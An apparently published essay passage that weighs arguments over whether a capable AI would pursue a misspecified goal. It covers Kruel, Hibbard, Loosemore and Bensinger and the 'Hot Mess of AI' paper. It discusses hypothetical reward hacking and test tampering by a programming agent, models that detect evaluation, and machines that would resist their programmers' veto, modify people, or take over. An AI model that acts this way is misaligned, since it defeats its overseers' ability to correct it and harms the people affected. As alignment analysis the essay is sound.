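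The critic can therefore restate the premise without equivocating by saying that a machine that competent engineers have tested and released will do what they intended. This version has much in its favor. Anyone who watched the robot tip dust onto the floor would send it back. Rudner and Toner note that the simplest specification problems usually become obvious well before a system is in real use. They also describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. It had learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it gave lower ratings to résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers discovered this themselves after several months, and it is unclear how much anyone used the tool in practice.

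The premise is now a claim about how good the tests are rather than a truism about machines, so the critic has to prove it. He must show that testing would reveal any serious gap between intention and behaviour before a highly capable machine could do lasting damage. The tests may miss minor mistakes, such as a robot leaving some dust behind, because these do no great harm.

The cleaning robot shows why this is not easy. A tester who looks only at the score will prefer the robot that dumps its dust. One who inspects the floor at the end of the run will find nine units there and reject it. But the robot could also earn the same 91 points by collecting nine units and tipping them out, repeating this until it has done so nine times, and then collecting all ten units in the last ten steps. The floor would be spotless at step 100, though it was never clean before then. Both plans earn the same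 score, so whether the robot passes the inspection is a matter of luck. To catch it reliably, the tester must watch the whole run.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this remedy. It presents a set of simple test environments, each with a *performance function*, a second score that measures the intended behaviour and is hidden from the system. For the cleaning robot, this might be the average amount of dust on the floor over the whole run, which would distinguish the robot that cleans as intended from both kinds of dumper. But someone has to write the performance function too, and it can leave out something important, as the first score did. Even a good measure shows only what happens in the cases people try, so testing the program that adds when it should multiply on 2 and 2 alone would miss the error.

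Even a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the program does what its designers intended. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes a way to certify small neural networks that language models write, so that a user knows on which inputs a network is exact. The certificate covers only agreement with the specification. If someone supplies an outdated tax schedule, the method will certify a network that calculates the wrong tax. Certification is still useful because it closes the gap between the stated objective and the program, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the stated objective and the intention.

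The critic's claim about testing is not yet true of AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. It also warns that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less trustworthy. Bridge builders have never had this problem, because a bridge behaves the same whether or not someone is inspecting it.

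Better engineering may well produce better tests, and a critic can reasonably expect it to. But he can't support that expectation by repeating that machines do what they were designed to do. He needs either evidence that the tests will be good enough or a separate argument that a machine that got its designers' intentions badly wrong would get too much else wrong to be dangerous.

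## Kruel's argument that a dangerous AI would have to work as intended

Alexander Kruel offered an argument of that kind in 2013, in a long exchange on LessWrong, where he posted as XiXiDu. He did not think AI was safe. He expected it to cause catastrophes, and he accepted that malicious people could do great harm with an obedient machine. He rejected only the idea of a "dumb superintelligence", a machine that outwits the whole of humanity because of a mistake about its own purpose. Shortened, his ten steps are:

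1. Superhuman general intelligence, reached by a seed AI that improves itself, is a very small target that leaves little room for error.
2. Designed systems do not behave intelligently by accident.
3. So an AI will outsmart people only if people set out to make it able to, and succeed.
4. Intelligence is useful because it lets a system hit small targets in large, unstructured spaces of possibilities.
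5. Taking over the world means hitting a great many such targets.
6. People will design almost all of the first advanced AIs.
7. So the purpose of such an AI will very likely come from people.
8. It is easier to build an AI that applies its intelligence to everything than one that applies it only to some things.
9. So an AI able to take over the world will very likely not be confused about its purpose, unless its makers wanted it to be.
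10. So nearly all the dangerous AIs that people design will be ones that malicious people made dangerous on purpose.

A target is small if very few possible designs or plans would reach it. Kruel made an exception for AI that people evolve or copy from the brain. Hardly anyone disputes that people will design the first advanced AIs, or that taking over the world would be difficult. The argument depends on his claims about the small target, accidents, and an AI applying its intelligence to everything, including its own purpose.

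### Hitting one small target and missing another

Kruel was very probably right that few possible machine designs would have superhuman intelligence. To take over the world, an AI would have to solve many hard problems correctly, so its builders must have got a great many things right. Kruel asked whether they would be more likely to build a machine that works perfectly in all those respects but does something stupid, or one that fails at the stupid thing because it does other stupid things too.

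Rob Bensinger, his main opponent in the exchange, answered that a device can work as intended in some respects and not in others. Every device that has disappointed its designers still had some of the properties they intended. He argued that a programmer who can achieve one precise goal will not necessarily achieve every other precise goal that would benefit him.

Some invented numbers show how the two positions differ. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 20 abilities, and its builders have a 90% chance of getting each one right and a 90% chance of getting its purpose right, all independently. The chance that all 20 abilities work is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, and the chance that they all work but the purpose is wrong is about 1.2%. Accidentally dangerous machines are rare, as Kruel expected, but so are capable machines of any sort, and one in ten of those still has the wrong purpose. Developers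 also keep repairing a machine that fails until it works.

Kruel's argument therefore works only if the successes are correlated. They might be, because a builder who is careful about one thing is often careful about others. Suppose half of all builders are careful and have a 99% chance of getting each thing right, including the machine's purpose, while the other half are careless and have a 90% chance. Before we know anything about a machine, the chance that its purpose is wrong is 5.5%. If we then learn that all 20 abilities worked at the first attempt, the chance that a careful builder made it rises to about 87%, and the chance of a wrong purpose falls to about 2.2%.

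So a machine's competence is some evidence that its builders also got its purpose right. That evidence is much weaker if they got the abilities right by trial and error, because a careless builder who keeps testing and repairing will also end up with 20 working abilities.

### What reality corrects

Bensinger thought that capability is much easier to repair in this way than friendliness. One of his two reasons was that capability helps with almost any goal, while friendliness helps with hardly any. If the builders of a self-improving AI get its goal slightly wrong, becoming more intelligent will still help it reach that goal. A small design mistake is therefore much more likely to destroy the machine's friendliness than its intelligence.

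Bensinger's other reason is that contact with the world corrects mistakes about the world. If a machine forecasts sunshine and it rains, the rain is evidence that something is wrong with its forecasts, but a machine that resolves an ethical dilemma badly gets no such evidence unless a person supplies it. He inferred that even a clumsy seed AI could gradually make itself more capable, whereas a half-good machine that edited its own values would be at least as likely to make them worse as better.

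People do supply such signals when customers complain and programmers fix the problems. But this works only when people notice what the machine did and judge it correctly, whereas a bad forecast fails whether or not anyone is watching. Bensinger's further claim that friendliness is an all-or-nothing target is weaker, and he mostly asserted it without argument. Human values are imperfect and differ from person to person, yet most people get along tolerably with others. He replied that humans have never had unlimited power and that most would unintentionally do terrible harm with it, which may be right but has never been tested.

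Kruel replied that a wrong purpose would interfere badly with what the creators wanted long before the machine could deceive or overpower them, so they would notice in time. He also argued that the machine couldn't hide its plans, because programmers can inspect its algorithms. Others on the forum were less confident about inspection. One cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent. Another described ordinary large software projects, which contain huge amounts of code, some written by exhausted people two days before a deadline.

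If Kruel relies on people noticing the mistake in time, he has moved to the ordinary-engineering view. He is then arguing that builders who gave a machine a badly wrong purpose would catch the mistake while the machine was still weak, and no longer that such a machine could not be very capable.

### Intelligent behaviour by accident

Kruel used ordinary software as evidence that designed systems do not behave intelligently by accident. Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics, will not happen to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem, unless someone programs it to. He knew of no designed program that had achieved something complex and marvellous that its programmers did not intend. He concluded that unintended consequences are chaotic. A narrow program that goes wrong usually crashes or freezes, and a self-driving car that can no longer drive will stop. Yet his opponents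 expected a general AI to go wrong by doing the wrong thing superhumanly well.

One commenter answered with the example of a spreadsheet that runs without trouble but gives wrong answers because its arithmetic is slightly off. Another imagined a program that calculates the path of a tennis ball in order to move a racket and hit the ball back. One wrong instruction makes the racket always avoid the ball. To dodge every shot, the program still has to calculate the path as accurately as it would to return one.

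Kruel is right that nobody will get the calculation by accident. The program can predict where the ball will go because a programmer designed it to. The dodging is unintended but not chaotic, because the program is using an intended skill for an unintended aim. The same is true of the cleaning robot that tips out its dust and collects it again. Kruel's premise supports his conclusion that builders must intend an AI's intelligence, but not that they must intend whatever the AI uses its intelligence to achieve.

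Another participant objected that the simplest general agents in the research literature contain no human values. He mentioned AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI maximises a score, and its equations include nothing about peace or happiness. Kruel doubted that anyone could turn such a model into a practical machine, and added that a self-driving car does not need more human values in its code as it becomes more autonomous.

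But Kruel said he would regard a general AI able to take over the world as a threat to humanity's survival if making it work took fewer lines of code than keeping it from taking over. He did not believe that this was so. Bensinger's side roughly did, but neither side could check by counting lines because neither had a general AI.

### A machine that interprets its own instructions

Kruel also argued that a generally intelligent machine would use its intelligence to work out what its instructions meant. He observed that more intelligent systems need less precise input. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code for the computer, needs exact instructions, while IBM's question-answering system Watson and Apple's assistant Siri could already handle loosely worded questions. For an AI to misunderstand its purpose, he argued, its creators would have to do extra work to make it suspend this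 ability only when interpreting that purpose.

He also thought such an AI would be unable to act. A machine told to make a chair needs a specified size and material, or a way to choose them. He argued that a machine with a badly designed objective and no way to refine it would face an infinite set of possible actions, and would either do nothing or still be deciding at the heat death of the universe.

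This is true of an objective that fails to rank the options, but a wrong objective can still rank them. If a furniture company tells its machine to make the cheapest object that will support 100 kilograms at a height of 45 centimetres, the machine will soon produce a crate.

The crate-making machine does not have to suspend its ability to interpret people, either. It may use that ability every day to answer customers' letters and predict which customers will complain. As with the heating system that can detect how much the parents care about their baby, this information need not change the machine's objective. Bensinger had written an essay about a genie of this sort, which understands its master's wish but does not care about it.

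Kruel replied that an AI able to take over the world would already have to care about having accurate beliefs, making workable plans and not getting caught. He asked why it would be any harder to make it care about doing what people mean. Bensinger's point about capability answers this fairly well. Accurate beliefs and good plans help with nearly any goal, so a machine with any ambitious goal has a reason to pursue them, and the programmers do not have to add each one separately.

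Kruel admitted that his conclusion does not follow if the AI does not care to learn its purpose. He thought there were good reasons, drawn largely from the history of software, to expect that an AI made by people would care.

### The trend in software

Kruel argued that present software is better than earlier software at understanding and doing what people mean, and that the next generation will be better still, as will the one after that. His opponents expected a later generation to be superhumanly good at understanding what people mean but catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing it. He asked what was supposed to happen between those earlier generations and this one.

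Critics usually replied that no software cared what its user meant. One explained that Siri only matched the word "where" to a list of question types and passed the question to a map service. Another pointed out that no photocopier changed an innocent word into an obscene one, as autocorrect was said to do, and that every new function takes a lot of human testing before it works as people want. Kruel asked what the word "care" added. He argued that if he wants a list of Fibonacci numbers (the series in which each number is the sum of the two before it) and a program prints one, it has done what he wants. He also argued that understanding comes in degrees, since a program that transcribes 98% of his speech correctly is better than one that transcribes 95%.

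Kruel has turned out to be largely right about understanding. The LessWrong post *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out that Bostrom once imagined programmers would have to give an AI a formal criterion for what counted as a solution, whereas people can now describe the code they want in ordinary language and a model will write it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that models grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty at the start of their development, because they are trained on a vast amount of human writing. This weakens Bensinger's argument that programmers could not simply tell a seed AI to follow the true meaning of their words because it might be too primitive to understand that instruction. The same post adds, however, that a model can know what these concepts mean without being motivated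 by them.

Programs have become better both at understanding requests and at carrying them out, partly because a program that misunderstands a request can hardly carry it out. Better understanding removes that cause of failure, but there may be others, and the trend gives us little information about causes that were unimportant while software was weak. The trend is also in how often programs go wrong, not in how much damage they do. An assistant that can only set alarms may misunderstand one request in twenty and cause someone to oversleep, while one that manages a company's accounts may go wrong once in a thousand requests and do more harm. One of Kruel's critics remarked that a foolish adult can do far more harm than a bright child, since only the adult is allowed to drive.

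Kruel guessed that his opponents would fill the gap in his series with a sudden jump from narrow programs to a seed AI that quickly made itself superhuman. He wrote that he would agree with them completely about the risk if he accepted such a jump. But he thought the transition would be gradual, with people involved at every stage.

Another participant said that the market would select software that cares what people mean. Bensinger answered that it would select software that at first appears to care. As long as buyers can tell the difference and the mistakes are small enough to survive, the two kinds of selection have nearly the same result, and Kruel's trend should continue. Once buyers can no longer check the work, they can judge the software only by whether it appears to care.

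### Could people who prevent errors make the fatal one?

Kruel's other supporting argument started from the premise that people want their machines to detect and prevent errors. He claimed that a machine would not threaten humanity's survival unless it did this better than people do. To build such a machine, he argued, people would need to become dramatically better at detecting and preventing errors themselves, and people who had improved that much would not make the mistake that created a murderous AI.

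His opponents disputed nearly every line. They pointed out that asteroids and supervolcanoes could kill everyone without preventing any errors. Kruel could fairly answer that he meant dangers that come from intelligence, but his opponents also cited governments, which constantly make mistakes and are still dangerous because of their resources.

The claim that people must improve first is also doubtful. Fallible people already make things that catch particular errors better than they themselves can. Samuel's checkers program learned to avoid blunders that Samuel would have made, and he did not have to become a better player to write it.

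Critics also complained that Kruel used "error" for two very different things, a machine's false belief about the world and conduct that people do not want. The racket that dodges every tennis ball has no false belief about the ball. The programmer made the error, and if the program gets better at finding faults in its own calculations, it will dodge more reliably.

When someone asked whether self-correcting software was therefore impossible, another commenter replied that it is possible if the software contains a correct definition of "correct" and the part with that definition controls the rest. He guessed that defining improved performance in code would be fairly easy, but that defining moral improvement would be difficult.

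Kruel is right that error-finding tools help the people who build AI as well as the AI itself, and that builders with better tools will make fewer mistakes. But another critic pointed out that even automatic proof does not help someone who proves the wrong thing.

### Do capable systems fail chaotically?

Kruel's premise that unintended behaviour is chaotic is partly a matter of fact, and researchers have now measured something close to it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models that go wrong do so consistently, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or inconsistently, like a person whose life is a "hot mess". They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

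error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its separate attempts scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from inconsistency.

In programming tasks, a model's code either passes a test or fails it. If a model fails a test in 3 of 30 attempts, its error is 0.1 and its average score is 0.9. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is the remaining 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.09 ÷ 0.1 = 0.9. A model that fails all 30 times has an error of 1 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

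Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are now well behind the best models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks, and safety questions on topics such as self-preservation, attempting each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

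The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of about 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

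Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Kruel expected something very close to this.

Critics thought the paper's claims were too strong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that a share of error is not incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, an almost perfect model whose rare errors are scattered is highly incoherent, while a broken program that always gives the same answer is entirely coherent. RobertM also called the results on model size mixed at best. For the Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell as size increased on four of the five groups of questions.

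In comments under RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They stood by what they consider their most robust finding, that errors are less consistent on longer tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts this correlation but suggests that it may come from the questions, since longer reasoning can probably make more of the answers look plausible. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

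The main difficulty for Kruel's argument is that the measure compares separate attempts, while his argument requires a system that goes wrong to be incompetent within a single attempt. Suppose a programming agent works honestly in 27 of 30 attempts and finds an ingenious way to tamper with the test in the other 3. If we count those 3 as failures, its error-incoherence is again 0.9, even though it planned each piece of tampering well. The research team acknowledged in the comments that they had not studied whether the errors within one attempt fit together.

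They replied to RobertM that inconsistency would still be reassuring, because a model's unwanted goals would then vary between copies and over time. In their measurements, a system's steady scheming against its makers would show up as bias. The reply is partly right. A plan that needs many copies of a model to cooperate for months will probably fail if the copies keep changing their aims, and Kruel had argued that taking over the world would require a great many successes. But a less ambitious disaster may need only a single attempt.

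The results support Kruel's argument least when objectives are badly chosen. Every task had a well-defined right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believed that training had not rewarded the models for anything importantly different. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. They worry that the second gap would then make up most of the error if people had specified the objective badly. The cleaning robot went wrong in this way. Because of this worry, Hägele and colleagues recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

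Even where the objective is right, people can't count on an AI's inconsistency over long tasks to keep protecting them. The inconsistency that would ruin a takeover also ruins useful work, so developers have a strong commercial reason to get rid of it. As RobertM pointed out, the leading companies are already putting considerable effort into systems that reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods.

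## Whether a superintelligence could misread its own goal

Kruel expected that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would work out what its makers wanted. Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore argued similarly against two well-known stories of AI disaster. In one, a superintelligence fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In the other, it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. In both stories, the machine seems to have absurdly misunderstood what "happiness" means.

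### Smiling faces

The smiling faces come from a criticism of Hibbard's own design for a friendly machine. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that laws such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics could not make intelligent machines safe, because laws are always ambiguous. He did not want a superintelligent machine searching them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, by which he meant values that encourage some behaviours and discourage others as the machine learns.

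Hibbard's design had two stages. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. These machines could also learn to predict how happy people would be in future. Hibbard warned that a machine whose only value was average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

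Yudkowsky quoted the design as an example of technical failure in a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He used the term for code that runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmer thinks it does. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence that took its values from the network might cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smiling faces. The machine would seem to work well during development because, while it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

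In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. The two had argued about this by email that June (Hibbard, 2006). Hibbard first objected, on 5 June, that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of the design, one that failed at distinctions trivial for people. Two days later he asked whether Yudkowsky was describing a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness.

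Yudkowsky's version was cruder than the original design, which relied on much more than smiles. But Hibbard's question was a good one, and it applies just as well to the original design.

### Telling faces apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky (2006) answered on 12 June that he was describing a failure of friendliness. He distinguished telling two things apart from sorting them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of a smiley face just by checking whether the pixels differ. To sort them into smiles and non-smiles, it needs a rule, and the pictures don't show which rule its makers have in mind.

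Labelled examples narrow down the rule but do not determine it. Take pictures made of only four squares, each black or white. There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 such pictures, and 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 ways to sort them into two groups. If a trainer labels ten, 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways of sorting all sixteen still agree with every label. Yudkowsky's own example was a black-and-white image 256 squares on a side. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup> such images, and nobody could label more than a tiny share. The network has to label new pictures according to some bias in its design, perhaps towards simple rules, and its trainers may not share that bias.

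Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of the photographs, and it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had learned from the same examples.

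A superintelligence would have much more information than 100 photographs, since it would know what armies are and why they look for tanks. Hibbard (2006) made a similar point on 15 June. He wrote that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about how to sort things, and that they agree almost unanimously that a tiny smiley face is not a human being. A sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to sort things as people do if its learning is rewarded for agreeing with them.

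Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could learn how people sort faces, but his conclusion depends on the condition about rewards. A machine can have two separate ways of sorting faces. One predicts what people would call a smile, and it improves as the machine learns more about people. The other determines the machine's rewards, and in the 2001 design engineers fix it in advance. The machine could therefore correctly predict that people would reject the tiny faces and still be rewarded for them.

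So the machine in the story need not lack intelligence. Yudkowsky (6 June 2006) suggests that it looks stupid only because people tend to measure stupidity by distance from what they themselves want.

People also lack an agreed answer when technology creates new cases. Yudkowsky pointed out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody was on life support then, so the people labelling the pictures would never have considered the question. Hibbard accepted that there would be ambiguous cases and minor disagreements, and claimed only that the AI would follow the consensus where there was one.

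Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition by 2006. His 2004 design would use two sets of learning processes. The first would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be reinforced when people agreed with it. The second would learn how to behave, and would be reinforced by happiness as the first set recognised it. Yudkowsky thought the machine could misread agreement too, and might make vast numbers of tiny loudspeakers that played sounds of approval.

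Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the design. In this version, the machine recognised people and their emotions as accurately as humans do, counted the dead as maximally unhappy so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people, and gave unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared these improvements to rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic. That was a poor answer because, as Hibbard argued, defeating a weak version of a design does not show what is wrong with a strong one.

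### The error that Hibbard accepted

Hibbard later found a fault in the strong version himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) explained that he had refined the idea in 2008 so that the AI would learn to recognise and value people's long-term life satisfaction. He wrote that this was an error because such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiling faces was wrong, but he called it moot.

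The machine in Hibbard's corrected example doesn't misidentify anything. The people it has modified are people, and they really are satisfied. It understands them very well and achieves the stated objective in a way its designers would have hated. Hibbard had accused Yudkowsky of combining great intelligence with a stupid mistake, but this machine can cause a disaster without making one.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a remedy. The AI would learn human values statistically, because he thought people could never write them down adequately as rules. It would also judge what happens at one time from the point of view of people at a different time. Suppose a machine in 2030 can either improve people's lives in ordinary ways or alter their brains. Some invented ratings out of ten show the difference:

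| Plan | Rating by the people of 2040 | Rating of the same future by the people of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve lives | 8 | 8 |
| Alter brains | 10 | 1 |

A machine that maximises the ratings people give in 2040 will alter their brains to get higher ratings. If it instead uses the judgement of the people of 2030, it will leave their brains alone, because changing people later can't raise that rating. The drawback is that people's values may change for good reasons between 2030 and 2040. Hibbard also discussed how an AI should adapt to a changing humanity. He presented the book as a snapshot of continuing research and wrote that there was ultimately no limit to the effort that ethical AI merits, so he evidently did not think the problem incoherent.

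Earlier in 2012, Hibbard had still argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's survival is intelligent enough to learn human values. He made this argument in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a correspondence with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

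Hibbard answered that every reasonable person would give human extinction the worst possible value, so any reasonable way of combining people's values would do the same. Muehlhauser objected that some people think extinction would be better than continued suffering, and that people would also hate many futures in which they survive, such as living in zoos run by AIs. Hibbard had no proof of a solution and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. He was more worried that an AI would understand its rich and powerful owners perfectly and help them dominate everyone else.

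### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, extended Hibbard's charge of contradiction to a class of disaster stories. The title refers to Gary Marcus's suggestion in *The New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on intravenous dopamine. Loosemore treated MIRI's story of people happily sitting in jars as another version of this example. He pointed out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed such a plan as the best way to make everyone happy. He did not see why the same proposal should count as superintelligent when it came from a machine, and he complained that his opponents had redefined "intelligence" so that it would.

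Loosemore thought these stories depended on the assumption that once an AI has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning might be wrong, even when people show it evidence. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible. It would know that many of its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short.
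2. The machine in the disaster stories treats its conclusions as infallible. When its programmers explain that the drip plan comes from a design error, it replies that it doesn't care.
3. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate a contradiction between what it knows about its own fallibility and how it behaves.
4. So a machine of this kind would probably notice the contradiction and change its own design to get rid of it.
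5. The best new design would take as much context as possible into account, and would give a secure place to code that checks plans against the programmers' intentions.

Loosemore concluded that even the worst-designed machine of this kind would never carry out the drip plan. In a longer version of the paper, posted on LessWrong, he added that a machine that ignored an inconvenient fact about the drip would very likely have ignored other inconvenient facts throughout its development, and could never have become superintelligent.

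### What a fallible machine has reason to doubt

Loosemore is right that a superintelligence would know it could be wrong, but it is not clear which of the nanny's conclusions the programmers have shown to be wrong. The nanny may believe that the drips will produce more pleasure than anything else it could do. It may also have a belief about whether its programmers wanted drips. Their protest is excellent evidence about what they wanted, and a superintelligent nanny would accept it at once, though it may never have thought they wanted drips. The protest is not evidence against the belief about pleasure, and the nanny's decision depends on that belief if pleasure is its only final goal.

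In Loosemore's imagined conversation, the programmers tell the nanny that its reasoning can produce errors, and they give as a perfect example a design error that sets it against their intentions. But a design error is different from a reasoning error. If the nanny miscalculates the dose, it has reasoned badly. If the programmers wrote down "pleasure" when they wanted something richer, they made the mistake, and the nanny may have reasoned correctly from what they wrote.

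Suppose a driver wants to go to Newport in Wales but sets his satnav for Newport on the Isle of Wight. A very good satnav might estimate how often its traffic reports are wrong and recalculate the route whenever they were likely to be. However carefully it did this, it would still be finding the best way to the Isle of Wight, because uncertainty about the route is not a reason to change the destination.

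If the satnav's goal were instead to take the driver wherever he wanted to go, and it treated the address he entered only as evidence of where that was, his shouting that this was the wrong Newport would be a very good reason to turn round. Loosemore's argument works for a machine with this kind of goal. If the nanny's goal is to do what people mean by "make us happy", the drip is a misreading, and a superintelligence would be very unlikely to make it.

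Some of the people Loosemore criticised encouraged this confusion with descriptions that make it sound as if the machine is given a sentence and interprets it badly. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm described a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise rules and violates common sense, and Marcus compared his computer to a genie that gives us what we have asked for instead of what we truly desire. Loosemore was right to find such a misreading implausible in a superintelligence. But in the case of the smiling faces, the trained network determines what rewards the machine, without the machine interpreting a sentence.

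Loosemore's claim that the machine would repair itself has the same problem. A machine deciding whether to change its design would judge the expected results by the goal it already had. A nanny that valued only pleasure would have good reason to improve its estimates of doses and side effects. It would have no such reason to install code that let its programmers veto the drips, since it would expect less pleasure as a result. Loosemore said that the machine would recommend its own redesign to avoid becoming unstable, not because of any human values. That explains why it might become a better reasoner, but not why it would let its programmers overrule it.

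According to one of his defenders, Loosemore also suggested, more modestly, that an AI could switch to a safe mode when it found a contradiction of this kind. The proposal is sensible, but the defender acknowledged that the machine will do this only if someone has designed it to.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore also thought his opponents were imagining the wrong sort of machine, which he called Canonical Logical AI. In this design, symbols stand for definite things in the world, the machine combines them into statements with some degree of truth, and a separate part holds explicit goals and seeks the highest expected score. He contrasted it with "swarm relaxation", in which many simple parts adjust to one another until they settle into a state that satisfies their constraints as well as possible. The constraints are weak, meaning that the system will break any one of them if enough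 others conflict with it.

He expected such a system's values to work the same way. Suppose a nanny has three constraints: people should feel as much pleasure as possible (weight 5), they should consent to what happens to them (weight 4), and nobody should operate on them by force (weight 6). A plan gains the weight of each constraint it satisfies and loses the weight of each one it breaks.

forced dopamine drips: 5 − 4 − 6 = −5

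more public parks: −5 + 4 + 6 = 5

With the correct weights, the nanny builds parks. If a programmer mistakenly gives pleasure a weight of 15, the drips score 5 and the parks −5, so the nanny chooses the drips. One bad weight is enough to cause a disaster when there are only three constraints, but it almost never would be with thousands. In a later online discussion, Loosemore argued that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently and all at once.

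This is an advantage over a single stated goal, but the constraints need not fail independently. If the system learned all its constraints from people's reports of how content they were, a plan that made everyone report contentment could satisfy nearly all of them. Loosemore compared the process to seeing, in which a thousand clues together determine one interpretation of a scene. A critic replied that a scene has a correct interpretation, whereas people disagree about most moral questions. The critic added that very intelligent people have reasoned their way to some appalling policies, such as compulsory sterilisation.

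Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion people were already examples of what he called swarm relaxation intelligence. Developers have since built their most capable systems from trained networks instead of hand-written logic, so he was right that logic was not the only way to build an AI. But people are poor evidence that the alternative to logical AI is safe. Hibbard had called humanity xenophobic and genocidal, and thought it would be dangerous to give human beings superintelligence. Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example also starts from a trained neural network, which is much closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to the logical design he blamed.

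### Knowing and caring

In 2013, Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. Loosemore had written that a machine too confused to distinguish human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also fail to understand that a million amps would burn out its own circuits. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand both. In his essay, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that this disaster is impossible, because the machine was smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help him, and nobody designed it to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that it understood exactly what he meant and did not care.

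Here, a machine "cares" about something if it chooses plans partly because they bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. A burglar who studies when a family goes on holiday may know their wishes better than their neighbours do, but use that knowledge to rob them.

Loosemore's supporters can reply that programmers should simply make the machine care about what they mean. Bensinger answers that programmers must write the seed AI before there is a superintelligence that could understand "be friendly", so they can't ask the superintelligence how to write it. Even if they program the seed to adopt friendly values once it is clever enough to know what those are, something in the seed must already determine what will count as friendly. If that criterion is slightly wrong, the mature machine will still follow it, even though by then it knows what the programmers meant.

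He compared three ways of giving the machine a good goal:

- Programmers could solve the problem of meaning in general, build a machine that follows the real meaning of instructions, and then tell it to satisfy their preferences.
- They could solve the problem of preference in general, and program the machine directly to find out what people prefer and satisfy it.
- They could work out human preferences themselves and write those into the machine.

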